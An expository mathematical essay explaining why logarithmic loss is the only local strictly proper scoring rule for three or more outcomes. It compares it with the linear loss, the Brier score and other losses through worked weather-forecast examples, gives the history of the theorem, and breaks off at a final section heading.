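# Why logarithmic loss recovers true probabilities: the variational derivation and the conditions it needs

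## The question: which losses make the true probabilities the best report?

A scoring rule is a formula for grading probability forecasts. A forecaster gives a probability to each possible outcome, one of the outcomes happens, and the formula computes a score from the forecast and the outcome. The idea began in meteorology, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) review its spread to other fields in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. People now use scoring rules to grade probability forecasts of floods, electricity supply and epidemics. Economists use them to find out what people believe, and statisticians use them to fit models, by looking for the model whose probabilities get the best average score on the data.

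The best-known scoring rule is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Under several further conditions, only a logarithmic loss makes the true probabilities the best report. Anyone applying this uniqueness theorem to a particular loss has to check those conditions, because without them other losses can also make the true probabilities the best report.

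### Truth, report and loss

Zhang and Ding, in *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of a forecasting course, use a forecast of tomorrow's weather that gives 50% to neither rain nor snow, 30% to snow and 20% to rain. Suppose those figures are right. Call them the truth and write them in that order, with "dry" for the first outcome: $p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. The forecaster's report is a list $q = (q_1, q_2, q_3)$ of probabilities that also sum to one, and it may or may not agree with $p$. If outcome $i$ happens, she pays a loss $L(q, i)$. Before the outcome arrives she can only compare expected losses, that is, averages over the outcomes weighted by the truth:

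$$\sum_i p_i \, L(q, i).$$

A scoring rule is any function $L$ of the whole report and the outcome. The question is which choices of $L$ make the expected loss smallest at $q = p$.

$L$ is a loss, so lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, instead treat scores as rewards that the forecaster wants to maximise, so their formulas need a change of sign here. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that most later work minimises scores, and that scoring rules with this orientation should really be called loss functions. Logarithms are natural, written ln. Another base would only rescale the loss; for example, a base-2 logarithm is ln divided by about 0.693.

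### A reasonable loss that fails

Perhaps the simplest loss is one minus the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, but it does not make the true probabilities the best report. An honest forecaster in the weather example has a loss of 0.5 on a dry day, 0.7 if it snows and 0.8 if it rains, so her expected loss is 0.25 + 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.62. If she instead reports $(1, 0, 0)$, claiming to be certain that the day will be dry, her loss is 0 half the time and 1 the other half, so her expected loss falls to 0.5.

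The example is not a fluke of the numbers. The expected loss under this rule is

$$1 - (p_1 q_1 + p_2 q_2 + p_3 q_3),$$

and the bracket is an average of the three true probabilities, with the report supplying the weights. An average cannot exceed its largest member, and it reaches that member when all the weight sits there. Another way to see the problem is to move a little probability from snow to dry. Each hundredth she moves saves her 0.01 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.002 in expectation, and the saving stays the same however much she has moved already. Nothing ever tells her to stop.

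Zhang and Ding make the same point with a two-outcome example, in which someone who thinks snow has a 60% chance should announce 100%. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) work out the two-outcome case in full in *Properization*. The best report is 1 if the event's probability is above one half and 0 if it is below. With two outcomes, this loss coincides with the absolute error, the distance between the stated probability and the 1 or 0 that records what happened, so a familiar error measure has the same defect.

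The rule also fails for continuous outcomes. For these, the forecaster reports a density, a curve whose area over an interval is the probability of that interval, and the analogous rule rewards the height of her curve at the observed value. Gneiting and Raftery show that a forecaster whose true belief is the standard normal density raises her expected reward by reporting a uniform density on a narrow interval around zero instead. They call the rule improper "despite its intuitive appeal". Brehmer and Gneiting add that when the true density has a single symmetric peak, no best report exists, because she can always do better by concentrating her density more tightly around the peak.

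### Proper and strictly proper

A loss is *proper* if, for every truth $p$, no report has a smaller expected loss than $q = p$:

$$\sum_i p_i \, L(p, i) \;\le\; \sum_i p_i \, L(q, i) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q.$$

It is *strictly proper* if equality holds only when $q = p$. A loss that is proper but not strictly proper can fail to single out the truth. Misclassification error, used in machine learning, is an example, as Brehmer and Gneiting point out. The loss is 0 when the outcome the forecaster rated most probable happens, and 1 otherwise (ties aside). In the weather example, every report that rates dry most probable has an expected loss of 0.5, the lowest possible, so $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ does as well as the honest report. A forecaster who minimises this loss has no reason to get anything right except which outcome is most probable.

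The definition doesn't specify where $p$ comes from, and $p$ can be read in two ways. In the first, $p$ is what the forecaster believes. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012) use this reading in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, where the forecaster has actual beliefs about an unknown quantity and, according to decision theory, should minimise her expected loss under them. In the second, $p$ is the distribution that generates the outcomes, whatever anyone believes. Waghmare and Ziegel use this reading when they turn from questioning forecasters to fitting models. The algebra is the same for both, since $p$ enters only as a set of weights, but the conclusions differ. Under a strictly proper loss, a forecaster who mistakenly believes $(0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$ will report $(0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$, so the loss recovers her belief but not the actual chances of rain and snow. Below, "true probability" covers both readings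 and means the distribution that supplies the weights.

The requirement has to hold for every truth because the designer of the loss must fix it in advance, without knowing $p$, and relies on the forecaster to learn $p$. A loss that had to work for only one truth could have that truth built into its formula. Suppose the loss is $(q_1 - 0.5)^2$ if the day is dry, $(q_2 - 0.3)^2$ if it snows and $(q_3 - 0.2)^2$ if it rains. When the truth is $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, reporting it gives an expected loss of zero, and any other report gives a positive expected loss. But the same report is also best when the truth is $(0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$, or anything else, so the designer learns nothing about $p$ from it.

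### Two losses that work

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950, adds up squared gaps over all the outcomes. Each gap is the distance between the reported probability and 1, for the outcome that happened, or 0, for the others. Multiplying out the squares gives

$$L(q, i) = 1 - 2q_i + \sum_j q_j^2.$$

Zhang and Ding read this as a repair of the failed linear rule, and the formula supports their reading. The first two terms give the forecaster the same incentive as the linear rule, at twice the strength. The last term penalizes concentration. It is 1/3 for a report that spreads probability evenly over three outcomes and rises to 1 for a report of certainty. The incentive and the penalty balance exactly at $q = p$.

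Log loss is $L(q, i) = -\ln q_i$. In the weather example, the honest forecaster's loss is 0.693 on a dry day, 1.204 if it snows and 1.609 if it rains. Someone who gave snow a probability of only 0.1 would have a loss of 2.303 when it snowed. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the rule in 1952 in *Rational Decisions*, a paper that grew out of a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society the previous September. Good wanted to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates, and the paper already mentions a connection with information theory.

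Here are the expected losses for five reports, when the truth is $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$:

| Report | One minus the probability of what happened | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.099 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.620 | 0.620 | 1.030 |
| (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) | 0.595 | 0.635 | 1.051 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.550 | 0.760 | 1.263 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.500 | 1.000 | infinite |

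The linear loss keeps falling as the report grows more extreme, while the other two are lowest when the report matches the true probabilities. Checking five reports doesn't rule out a lower loss at some other report, but Gneiting and Raftery confirm that both rules are strictly proper for any finite number of outcomes.

The table gives two standard quantities. The expected loss of the honest report is the *entropy* of the scoring rule, here 0.620 for the Brier score and 1.030 for log loss, where it is the Shannon entropy. A report's *divergence* from the truth is its expected loss minus this entropy. The report $(0.6, 0.25, 0.15)$ has a divergence of 0.015 under the Brier score, which is the sum of its squared differences from $p$, and 0.021 under log loss, where it is called the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A loss is proper when the divergence is never negative. The linear loss is not proper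 because the report $(1, 0, 0)$ has a divergence of −0.12.

In the example, the honest forecaster's expected loss is 0.620 under both the linear loss and the Brier score. The two are equal for any $p$, because both are one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Brehmer and Gneiting remark on this coincidence in the two-outcome case. We therefore cannot tell whether a loss is proper from the expected loss of honest reports alone, and also have to look at the expected loss of other reports.

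### What locality adds

Both rules correct the fault in the linear loss, but the Brier score uses more of the forecast to do it. Its penalty for concentration depends on every $q_j$, including the probabilities of outcomes that did not happen. Suppose it snows after two forecasters both gave snow 0.3, one reporting $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and the other $(0.35, 0.3, 0.35)$. Both have a log loss of 1.204. Their Brier scores are 0.780 and 0.735, and these differ only because the forecasters divided the remaining 0.7 differently between the two outcomes that did not occur.

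A loss is *local* if it depends on the report only through the probability given to the outcome that occurred. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes that a local rule ignores other features of the distribution, "such as its shape". A local loss has the form $L(q, i) = s_i(q_i)$, with one function $s_i$ for each of the three outcomes. These functions may differ, so the same reported probability may incur a larger loss when it snows than when it rains. The linear loss is also local, so locality alone does not make honest reporting optimal.

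This is the point at which the logarithm becomes special. The fullest short statement comes from Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, and in the present notation it runs as follows. Suppose that

- there are finitely many possible outcomes, and at least three;
- truths and reports range over all lists of probabilities that sum to one and have every entry above zero;
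- the loss is a finite number and is local, so that $L(q, i) = s_i(q_i)$;
- the loss is strictly proper, so that for every truth $p$ the report $q = p$ is the only minimiser of expected loss.

Then there are a number $\lambda > 0$, the same for all outcomes, and constants $a_i$ such that

$$L(q, i) = a_i - \lambda \ln q_i.$$

Conversely, every loss of this form is strictly proper.

The constants $a_i$ and the scale $\lambda$ do not affect which report is best. Adding 1 to the loss whenever it snows raises the forecaster's expected loss by 0.3 whatever she reports, so her best report stays the same. Multiplying every loss by the same positive number does not change it either. Waghmare and Ziegel therefore count two scoring rules as equivalent when they differ only in these ways, and up to that equivalence log loss is the only rule left. If the same function must be used for all outcomes, the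 $a_i$ are all equal. Requiring strict propriety rules out the trivial case $\lambda = 0$, in which the loss does not depend on the report, so every report ties for best and the loss is only weakly proper.

Propriety alone does not single out log loss, because the Brier score and infinitely many other rules are also strictly proper. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) describes "a very wide variety" of proper rules and states that the log score is unique only among local ones with more than two outcomes. With only two outcomes, the second probability is one minus the first, so every loss is local and requiring locality excludes nothing. Requiring probabilities to be above zero keeps log loss finite.

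Sources credit the theorem to different people. Dawid and colleagues attribute it to José Bernardo in 1979, while *Scoring Rules Education* credits Shuford and colleagues, who wrote in 1966 about tests in which students assign probabilities to the possible answers. Versions of the theorem also differ in whether they assume smoothness. Waghmare and Ziegel call the log score the only differentiable rule of its kind, and Gneiting and Raftery say that Bernardo assumed regularity conditions, but Dawid and colleagues state the theorem without such conditions. A differentiable loss makes the proof much easier, because the minimum of expected loss must then satisfy an equation in the slopes of the functions $s_i$.

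## Deriving the logarithm with three or more outcomes

Take a local loss that uses the same function for every outcome, so that the forecaster's loss is $f(q_i)$ when outcome $i$ happens. Suppose also that $f$ has a slope $f'(x)$ at every $x$ between 0 and 1. In the weather example she chooses three positive numbers that sum to one, and her expected loss is

$$p_1 f(q_1) + p_2 f(q_2) + p_3 f(q_3).$$

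We want to find every $f$ for which $q = p$ is her best choice, whatever the true $p$ is. None of these assumptions involves a logarithm.

### The condition for a minimum

Start from some report and move a small amount of probability, $\varepsilon$, from snow to dry. The three numbers still sum to one. The dry term changes by about $p_1 f'(q_1)\,\varepsilon$ and the snow term by about $-p_2 f'(q_2)\,\varepsilon$, so the expected loss changes by about

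$$\varepsilon \, [\, p_1 f'(q_1) - p_2 f'(q_2) \,].$$

If the bracket is not zero, a small move in one direction or the other lowers the expected loss, and the report was not the best one. So at the best report the bracket is zero, and the same holds for every other pair of outcomes. The three products $p_i f'(q_i)$ are therefore equal. Call their common value $-\lambda$:

$$p_i f'(q_i) = -\lambda \quad \text{for } i = 1, 2, 3.$$

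$\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. Textbooks usually derive the same equations by adding $\lambda(q_1 + q_2 + q_3 - 1)$ to the expected loss and setting the derivative with respect to each $q_i$ to zero. The minus sign before $\lambda$ in these equations makes $\lambda$ positive when the loss falls as $q_i$ rises.

This step relies on positivity and locality. Because every entry of the report is above zero, the forecaster can move probability between outcomes in either direction. If she had given rain a probability of zero, she could only add to it, and the bracket would not have to equal zero. Because the loss is local, a change in $q_1$ affects only her loss on a dry day. Under the Brier score, it would affect her loss on all three kinds of day, and the equations would have extra terms.

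Honest reporting has to satisfy these equations for every truth. Putting $q = p$ gives

$$p_i f'(p_i) = -\lambda(p) \quad \text{for } i = 1, 2, 3.$$

We now write the multiplier as $\lambda(p)$ because each true distribution $p$ has its own minimisation problem, and so far the multiplier could differ between them.

The linear loss, $f(x) = 1 - x$, fails at this point. Its slope is −1 everywhere, so in the weather example the products are −0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. The gap of 0.2 between dry and snow equals the rate at which the forecaster gained earlier by moving probability from snow to dry.

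### From equal products to a logarithm

Write $g(x) = x f'(x)$. The condition now reads $g(p_1) = g(p_2) = g(p_3)$ for every truth. Pick any two positive numbers $x$ and $y$ with $x + y < 1$. Some truth contains both of them, because the third outcome can take up the remaining $1 - x - y$. Hence

$$g(x) = g(y) \quad \text{whenever } x + y < 1.$$

Two numbers that add up to one or more cannot appear together in a truth with three positive entries, but a small third number connects them. Take 0.7 and 0.6. The truth $(0.7, 0.1, 0.2)$ gives $g(0.7) = g(0.1)$, and the truth $(0.6, 0.1, 0.3)$ gives $g(0.6) = g(0.1)$, so $g(0.7) = g(0.6)$. In general, any $z$ smaller than both $1 - x$ and $1 - y$ will do. So $g$ takes the same value everywhere between 0 and 1. Call that value $-c$:

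$$x f'(x) = -c \quad \text{for all } 0 < x < 1.$$

Dividing by $x$ gives $f'(x) = -c/x$. The function $-c \ln x$ has this slope too, and two functions with the same slope throughout an interval differ by a constant there. So

$$f(x) = b - c \ln x.$$

With four or more outcomes, the argument is the same, except that the remaining outcomes share the probability $1 - x - y$. With only two outcomes, $y$ must be $1 - x$, so the condition links $x$ only to $1 - x$ and doesn't force $x f'(x)$ to be constant. *Entropy-Regularized Inference* (2025) overlooks this and uses two outcomes alone to conclude that $x f'(x)$ is constant.

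Since $\lambda(p) = -g(p_1)$ and $g$ is constant, the multiplier $\lambda(p)$ equals $c$ for every truth. This is the $\lambda$ that appeared as a scale factor in the theorem quoted earlier. Dawid and colleagues show directly that it is constant, for a wider class of losses that may also depend on the probabilities of some neighbouring outcomes. Their argument is short for a purely local loss. The multiplier depends only on $p_1$ by the equation for dry, and only on $p_2$ by the equation for snow. If the truth changes from $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ to $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, the probability of snow stays the same, so the multiplier does too, even though the probability of dry has changed. The argument needs a third outcome, here rain, so that the probability of dry can change while that of snow stays fixed. With two outcomes, the multiplier can vary. For example, under the loss $(1 - x)^2$ it is 0.5 when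 the truth is an even split and 0.42 when the truth is $(0.7, 0.3)$.

The constant $b$ is the loss that the forecaster approaches as the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred approaches one. The constant $c$ determines how quickly the loss grows as that probability falls. Halving the probability always adds $c \ln 2$ to the loss, whether from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.02 to 0.01.

### Testing a given loss

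With three or more outcomes, a smooth local loss recovers true probabilities only if its slope times $x$, the probability given to what happened, is constant. The loss $(1 - x)^2$, the squared gap between that probability and certainty, fails this test. Its slope is $-2(1 - x)$, so the product is $-2x(1 - x)$, which varies with $x$. For the weather forecaster, the products are −0.5 for dry, −0.42 for snow and −0.32 for rain. She can lower her expected loss by moving probability from rain, where the product is closest to zero, to dry, where it is most negative.

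To minimize her expected loss, the multiplier equations require $p_i(1 - q_i)$ to be the same for all three outcomes, which gives roughly $q = (0.613, 0.355, 0.032)$. That report has an expected loss of 0.387, against 0.400 for the honest one. For this small reduction, she reports a 3% chance of rain when the true probability is 20%. With two outcomes, this loss is half the Brier score and is strictly proper, so a check on two outcomes would not have revealed the problem.

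### The two papers of 1966

In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966), Shuford, Albert and Massengill wanted scoring systems for student tests to have the "reproducing property", their name for strict propriety. For questions with two possible answers, they gave a method for generating a practically endless number of such systems. For questions with more than two, their abstract mentions only "a negative result" about a certain subclass of them.

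That result is presumably the uniqueness theorem, since *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) credits them with proving it. *In favor of logarithmic scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) also credits them, with the condition that the rule be differentiable. It also quotes their complaint that the logarithmic system is "impossible to realize in practice", since no one can give a student a score of minus infinity. This may be why they considered the result negative.

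McCutcheon gives a short proof in a footnote, without using a multiplier. He replaces the third reported probability with $1 - q_1 - q_2$ and sets the two remaining derivatives to zero at $q = p$. The resulting equations show that $p_1 f'(p_1)$ and $p_2 f'(p_2)$ both equal $p_3 f'(p_3)$, so they equal each other. He also sets $f(1) = 0$, so that a student who was certain of the right answer has no loss. This makes $b$ zero and leaves only multiples of $-\ln x$.

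Shuford later put the rule to use in a computer-run test. Shuford and Brown (1974) explain the reasoning behind the test in *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, a RAND Corporation report. A student who assigned probability $r$ to the correct answer receives $A \log r + B$ points. Shuford and Brown require $A$ to be positive and suggest choosing the constants so that a student who spreads her probability evenly scores zero. On their 100-point scale, the score on a question with three possible answers is then $50 \log_{10}(3r)$. A student who assigned 0.5 to the correct answer earns 8.8 points, and one who assigned it 0.2 loses 11.1. The corresponding loss, in natural logarithms, is $b - c \ln r$ with $b \approx -23.9$ and $c \approx 21.7$.

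Mathematicians working on information measures reached the theorem from another direction. Aczél and Ostrowski, in *On the Characterization of Shannon's Entropy by Shannon's Inequality*, imagine a customer who asks an expert for probabilities and pays her only after the outcome is known. To "keep the expert honest", the customer wants a payment formula under which her expected earnings are highest when she states her real opinion. They trace the differentiable theorem to several earlier publications, among them Aczél and Pfanzagl's *Remarks on the measurement of subjective probability and information* (1966). Their title refers to a consequence of the theorem. Once $f$ is known, the expected loss of the honest report is

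$$\sum_i p_i (b - c \ln p_i) = b + c \Big( -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \Big),$$

which is the Shannon entropy up to a scale and an added constant. Someone who started with the problem of paying an expert, and had never heard of information theory, would arrive at Shannon's formula anyway.

Aczél and Ostrowski assume only that the honest report is best for one fixed number of outcomes greater than two. If it is best for questions with three outcomes, for example, that determines the form of the loss, without checking questions with four or five. They also prove the theorem without assuming that $f$ is differentiable, which requires a longer argument.

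### The sign of the constant

The derivation leaves the sign of $c$ open. It used only the fact that the expected loss is flat at the honest report, which would be true at a maximum as well as at a minimum. We therefore need the curvature to determine the sign.

The slope of $f$ is $-c/x$, so its second derivative is $c/x^2$. Move away from the honest report by small amounts $\varepsilon_1, \varepsilon_2, \varepsilon_3$ that sum to zero. The slope terms cancel, and the expected loss changes by approximately

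$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_i p_i \, \frac{c}{p_i^2} \, \varepsilon_i^2 \;=\; \frac{c}{2} \sum_i \frac{\varepsilon_i^2}{p_i}.$$

The sum on the right is positive for any nonzero move, so if $c$ is positive, every small departure from the truth raises the expected loss. The increase depends on the square of the move, so small errors add little. An error of a given size adds more when the outcome's true probability is low. Being off by 0.01 on an outcome with a 2% chance adds 25 times as much as being off by 0.01 on one with a 50% chance.

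If $c = 0$, the loss is the constant $b$, which strict propriety excludes. Aczél and Ostrowski allow it because they require only that no other report do better than the honest one.

If $c$ is negative, the honest report has the highest expected loss of any report. Take $c = -1$ and $b = 0$, so that the loss is $\ln q_i$, and lower is still better. The weather forecaster's expected loss is −1.030 if she reports honestly and −1.055 if she reports $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$. She can lower it without limit by moving the probability she reports for some outcome towards zero, so no best report exists.

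### Why log loss is strictly proper

Curvature at one point shows only that the honest report beats its near neighbours. Strict propriety says that it beats every other report, including distant ones. A single inequality is enough to prove this:

$$\ln t \le t - 1 \quad \text{for all } t > 0, \text{ with equality only at } t = 1.$$

The difference $t - 1 - \ln t$ has slope $1 - 1/t$, which is negative for $t$ between 0 and 1 and positive for $t$ above 1. The difference is therefore smallest at $t = 1$, where it is zero, so $\ln t \le t - 1$ for all $t > 0$.

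Now put $t = q_i / p_i$, multiply by $p_i$ and add over the outcomes:

$$\sum_i p_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i} \;\le\; \sum_i p_i \left( \frac{q_i}{p_i} - 1 \right) = \sum_i q_i - \sum_i p_i = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

Equality requires every ratio $q_i / p_i$ to be 1, which means $q = p$. The extra expected loss from reporting $q$ when the truth is $p$ is

$$\sum_i p_i (b - c \ln q_i) - \sum_i p_i (b - c \ln p_i) = -c \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{q_i}{p_i}.$$

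This is $c$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so for positive $c$ it is never negative and is zero only for the honest report. The proof does not depend on the number of outcomes, so log loss is also strictly proper with two outcomes.

Here is the inequality at work for the report $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$, in which the forecaster has moved a tenth from dry to snow.

| Outcome | Truth $p$ | Report $q$ | Ratio $t$ | $p \ln t$ | $p(t - 1)$ |
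|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.800 | −0.1116 | −0.1000 |
| Snow | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.333 | 0.0863 | 0.1000 |
| Rain | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | −0.0253 | 0 |

With $b = 0$ and $c = 1$, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.3466 + 0.3612 + 0.3219 = 1.0297 nats, where a nat is the unit of log loss for the natural logarithm. The report in the table has an expected loss of 1.0549 nats. The difference matches the 0.0253 in the last row, up to rounding. The curvature formula gives an increase of 0.0267, so it is fairly accurate even for a change of this size. The forecaster who mistakenly believes the chances are $(0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$, and reports them, has an expected loss of 1.3045 nats under the true chances.

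The inequality has other proofs. Aczél and Ostrowski call it Shannon's inequality and derive it from the rule that a geometric mean cannot exceed an arithmetic mean. The Book of Statistical Proofs' *Log probability is strictly proper scoring rule* instead solves the multiplier equations for the logarithm. These equations make $p_i / q_i$ the same for every outcome. Since both lists sum to 1, the ratio must be 1, so the honest report is the only flat point. The entry then checks the curvature by varying one probability at a time, with the last outcome absorbing the change. That check is not sufficient in general, because a surface can curve upward along each axis and downward along a diagonal. The conclusion still holds here because $-p_i \ln q_i$ is a convex function of $q_i$, and a sum of convex functions is convex.

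For densities, the same argument works with integrals in place of sums, provided the integrals are finite. *Persuasive Privacy* (2026) states strict propriety for countably many outcomes, such as the number of emails that arrive tomorrow. But a true distribution over infinitely many outcomes can have infinite entropy. Every report then has infinite expected loss, so the honest report does no better than any other. Strict propriety therefore requires the true distribution to have finite entropy, which it always does when there are finitely many outcomes.

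### A different function for each outcome

The customer may want the payment to depend on what happened as well as on the probability. Let the loss be $f_1(q_1)$ on a dry day, $f_2(q_2)$ if it snows and $f_3(q_3)$ if it rains, with three functions that need not be related. The multiplier condition becomes

$$p_i f_i'(p_i) = -\lambda(p) \quad \text{for } i = 1, 2, 3.$$

Write $g_i(x) = x f_i'(x)$. For dry and snow, the condition gives $g_1(x) = g_2(y)$ whenever $x + y < 1$. Hold $x$ fixed at 0.1. Then $g_2(y)$ equals $g_1(0.1)$ for every $y$ below 0.9, so $g_2$ is constant up to 0.9. Fixing $x$ at 0.01 extends this to 0.99, and smaller values of $x$ cover the rest of the interval. So $g_2$ is constant, and $g_1$ has to equal the same constant. Pairing rain with dry brings in $g_3$. All three products equal a single number $-c$, and integrating each slope separately gives

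$$f_i(x) = a_i - c \ln x.$$

Each integration adds its own constant $a_i$, but $c$ is the same for every outcome. Aczél (1984), in *Measuring information beyond communication theory*, states this version for any fixed number of outcomes above two and cites a proof he published in 1980. In his notation, the forecaster's payoff is $a \log q + h(E)$, where $E$ is the event that happened and $h$ can be any function of it. The converse needs no new proof because the constants $a_i$ do not affect which report is best.

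The log loss recovers the true probabilities only if $c$ is the same for every outcome. Suppose the customer cares more about snow and doubles the loss on snowy days, so that it is $-2 \ln q_2$ if it snows and $-\ln q_i$ otherwise. The multiplier equations then make each $q_i$ proportional to the true probability times its weight, which gives 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2. Dividing by their sum gives a best report of about $(0.385, 0.462, 0.154)$. The forecaster therefore reports snow as the most likely outcome, although she knows that a dry day is more likely. A customer who wants a local and strictly proper loss can add a constant to the loss when it snows, but cannot make the loss more sensitive to the probability of snow than to the other probabilities.

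## Why the derivation fails with two outcomes

Suppose the forecaster only has to say whether it will snow tomorrow. She gives snow a probability $q$, which leaves $1 - q$ for no snow, and the true probability of snow is $p = 0.3$. As before, her loss is a smooth function $f$ of the probability she gave to what happened, and the function is the same for both outcomes. Her expected loss is

$$p f(q) + (1 - p) f(1 - q).$$

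Its slope in $q$ is $p f'(q) - (1 - p) f'(1 - q)$, which must be zero at $q = p$. Since this has to hold for every truth, we get

$$x f'(x) = (1 - x) f'(1 - x) \quad \text{for all } 0 < x < 1.$$

With two outcomes, the equation only requires $x f'(x)$ to have the same value at $x$ and $1-x$. Its values at 0.3 and 0.7 must match, for example, but they can differ from its values at 0.4 and 0.6. With three outcomes, $x f'(x)$ had to be constant because the pairs overlapped.

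### All the smooth solutions

Write $h(x) = -x f'(x)$. The condition becomes $h(x) = h(1 - x)$, so $h$ is symmetric about one half, and

$$f'(x) = -\frac{h(x)}{x}.$$

Any smooth symmetric $h$ gives a loss whose expected value is flat at the honest report. To see whether the flat point is a minimum, put this formula into the slope of the expected loss and use $h(1 - q) = h(q)$:

$$-\frac{p\,h(q)}{q} + \frac{(1 - p)\,h(q)}{1 - q} = \frac{h(q)}{q(1 - q)}\,(q - p).$$

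If $h$ is positive, the slope of the expected loss is negative for every $q$ below $p$ and positive for every $q$ above it, so the expected loss has its unique global minimum at $q = p$.

If $h$ were negative around some point, a forecaster whose true probability lay there could lower her expected loss by moving her report away from it in either direction, so $h$ can't be negative anywhere. It can be zero at isolated points, but strict propriety rules out an interval of zeros. If $h$ were zero between 0.4 and 0.6, a forecaster who believed 0.45 would have the same expected loss for every report in that range.

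*Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2010) gives this result in a form that also allows a different function for each outcome, and credits it to Shuford and colleagues. It describes each loss by a weight function $w$, which in our notation is $w(x) = h(x)/[x(1 - x)]$. The slope of the expected loss is then $(q - p)\,w(q)$.

Four members of the family appear below. The spherical rule divides the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, then subtracts the result from one. The last loss comes from boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak classifiers into a stronger one.

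| Loss | $f(x)$ | $h(x)$ | $h$ at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | $-\ln x$ | $1$ | 1, 1, 1 |
| Squared loss | $(1 - x)^2$ | $2x(1 - x)$ | 0.5, 0.42, 0.32 |
| Spherical rule | $1 - x / \sqrt{x^2 + (1 - x)^2}$ | $x(1 - x) / (x^2 + (1 - x)^2)^{3/2}$ | 0.707, 0.475, 0.285 |
| Boosting loss | $2\sqrt{(1 - x)/x}$ | $1/\sqrt{x(1 - x)}$ | 2, 2.182, 2.5 |

A designer can construct another proper loss by choosing any positive function on the lower half of the interval, mirroring it onto the upper half, dividing by $-x$ and integrating. Equivalently, as Reid and Williamson show, the designer can choose a decreasing $f$ on one half, and propriety then determines $f$ on the other.

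The linear loss that failed at the start can serve as one of the halves. Let $f(x) = 1 - x$ when $x$ is at least one half. The symmetry condition then requires $f(x) = x - \ln(2x)$ below one half, which grows without limit as $x$ approaches zero. A forecaster who believes snow has a 30% chance now has an expected loss of 0.453 if she reports 30%, 0.467 if she reports 40% and 0.475 if she reports 20%. Under the purely linear loss she would have reported that snow was impossible, but the steeper penalty for low probabilities removes the incentive to do so.

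If the loss function may differ between the two outcomes, the designer has even more freedom. The condition becomes $p f_1'(p) = (1 - p) f_2'(1 - p)$, with $f_1$ for snow and $f_2$ for no snow. The designer can choose almost any smooth decreasing function for $f_1$, and the equation then determines $f_2$ up to a constant. For example, the loss can be $1 - q$ when it snows and $y - 1 - \ln y$ when it doesn't, where $y = 1 - q$. But with three outcomes, all the functions must be logarithms with the same scale.

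### What the choice of $h$ changes

All these losses have their lowest expected value when the forecaster reports the true probability, but they differ in how much they penalize missing it. If the true chance of snow is 30% and the forecaster reports 1%, a small increase in the report lowers the expected squared loss at a rate of 0.58 per unit of probability and the expected log loss at a rate of 29.3.

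Reid and Williamson credit Schervish with an interpretation of the weight function. Suppose a town sends out its gritting lorries whenever the reported chance of snow reaches a threshold $c$. Sending them out on a day without snow costs $c$, and keeping them in on a snowy day costs $1 - c$. With these costs, the town should grit when the true chance of snow is above $c$ and not when it is below. An honest report therefore leads to the best decision whatever the threshold. Adding up these costs over all thresholds, with weight $w(c)$ on threshold $c$, gives a proper loss. Schervish's theorem is that every proper two-outcome loss arises this way, provided a perfect forecast has no loss.

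The squared loss weights every threshold equally. Log loss has $w(c) = 1/(c(1 - c))$, which gives a 1% threshold about 25 times the weight of a 50% one. Both losses are proper, so propriety doesn't determine which one to use. Someone who needs to know whether the chance of a flood is 1% or 0.1% may prefer log loss, but the extra weight on low thresholds may not matter for deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

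Locality doesn't determine which loss to use either, since every loss is local when there are only two outcomes. The spherical rule depends on every reported probability in general, but the table expresses its two-outcome version in $x$ alone. Of the two forecasting websites Waghmare and Ziegel mention, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. On yes-or-no questions, neither site can use locality to justify its choice.

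### Adding the third outcome

Suppose the designer splits "no snow" into dry, with probability 0.5, and rain, with probability 0.2. If the designer still applies $(1 - x)^2$ to the outcome that occurs, the forecaster's best report is the dishonest one found earlier, about 0.613 for dry, 0.355 for snow and 0.032 for rain.

A forecaster who starts from an honest report gains by moving probability towards outcomes with a larger $h$, so $h$ gives the direction of the distortion. For the squared loss, $h$ is largest at one half, so she moves probability away from rain. If the truth were $(0.5, 0.35, 0.15)$, her best report would be about $(0.588, 0.412, 0)$, which gives rain zero probability although its true chance is 15%.

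The boosting loss distorts the report the other way, because its $h$ is smallest at one half. For the original true probabilities, its best report is about $(0.470, 0.305, 0.225)$, which overstates the chance of rain and understates the chance of a dry day. Both losses are strictly proper on every yes-or-no question, so experience with such questions would not reveal either problem.

With three outcomes, every member of the family except log loss fails for some true distribution. Since $h$ is symmetric, a non-constant $h$ must take different values at two points no greater than one half. The two points add up to less than one, so they can be the true probabilities of two outcomes, with the third outcome having the remaining probability. The forecaster can then gain by moving probability between the first two outcomes.

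The designer can preserve honesty by treating the forecast as three yes-or-no questions (will it be dry, will it snow, will it rain) and adding the squared losses. The total is the Brier score, which is not local.

### How the condition gets lost

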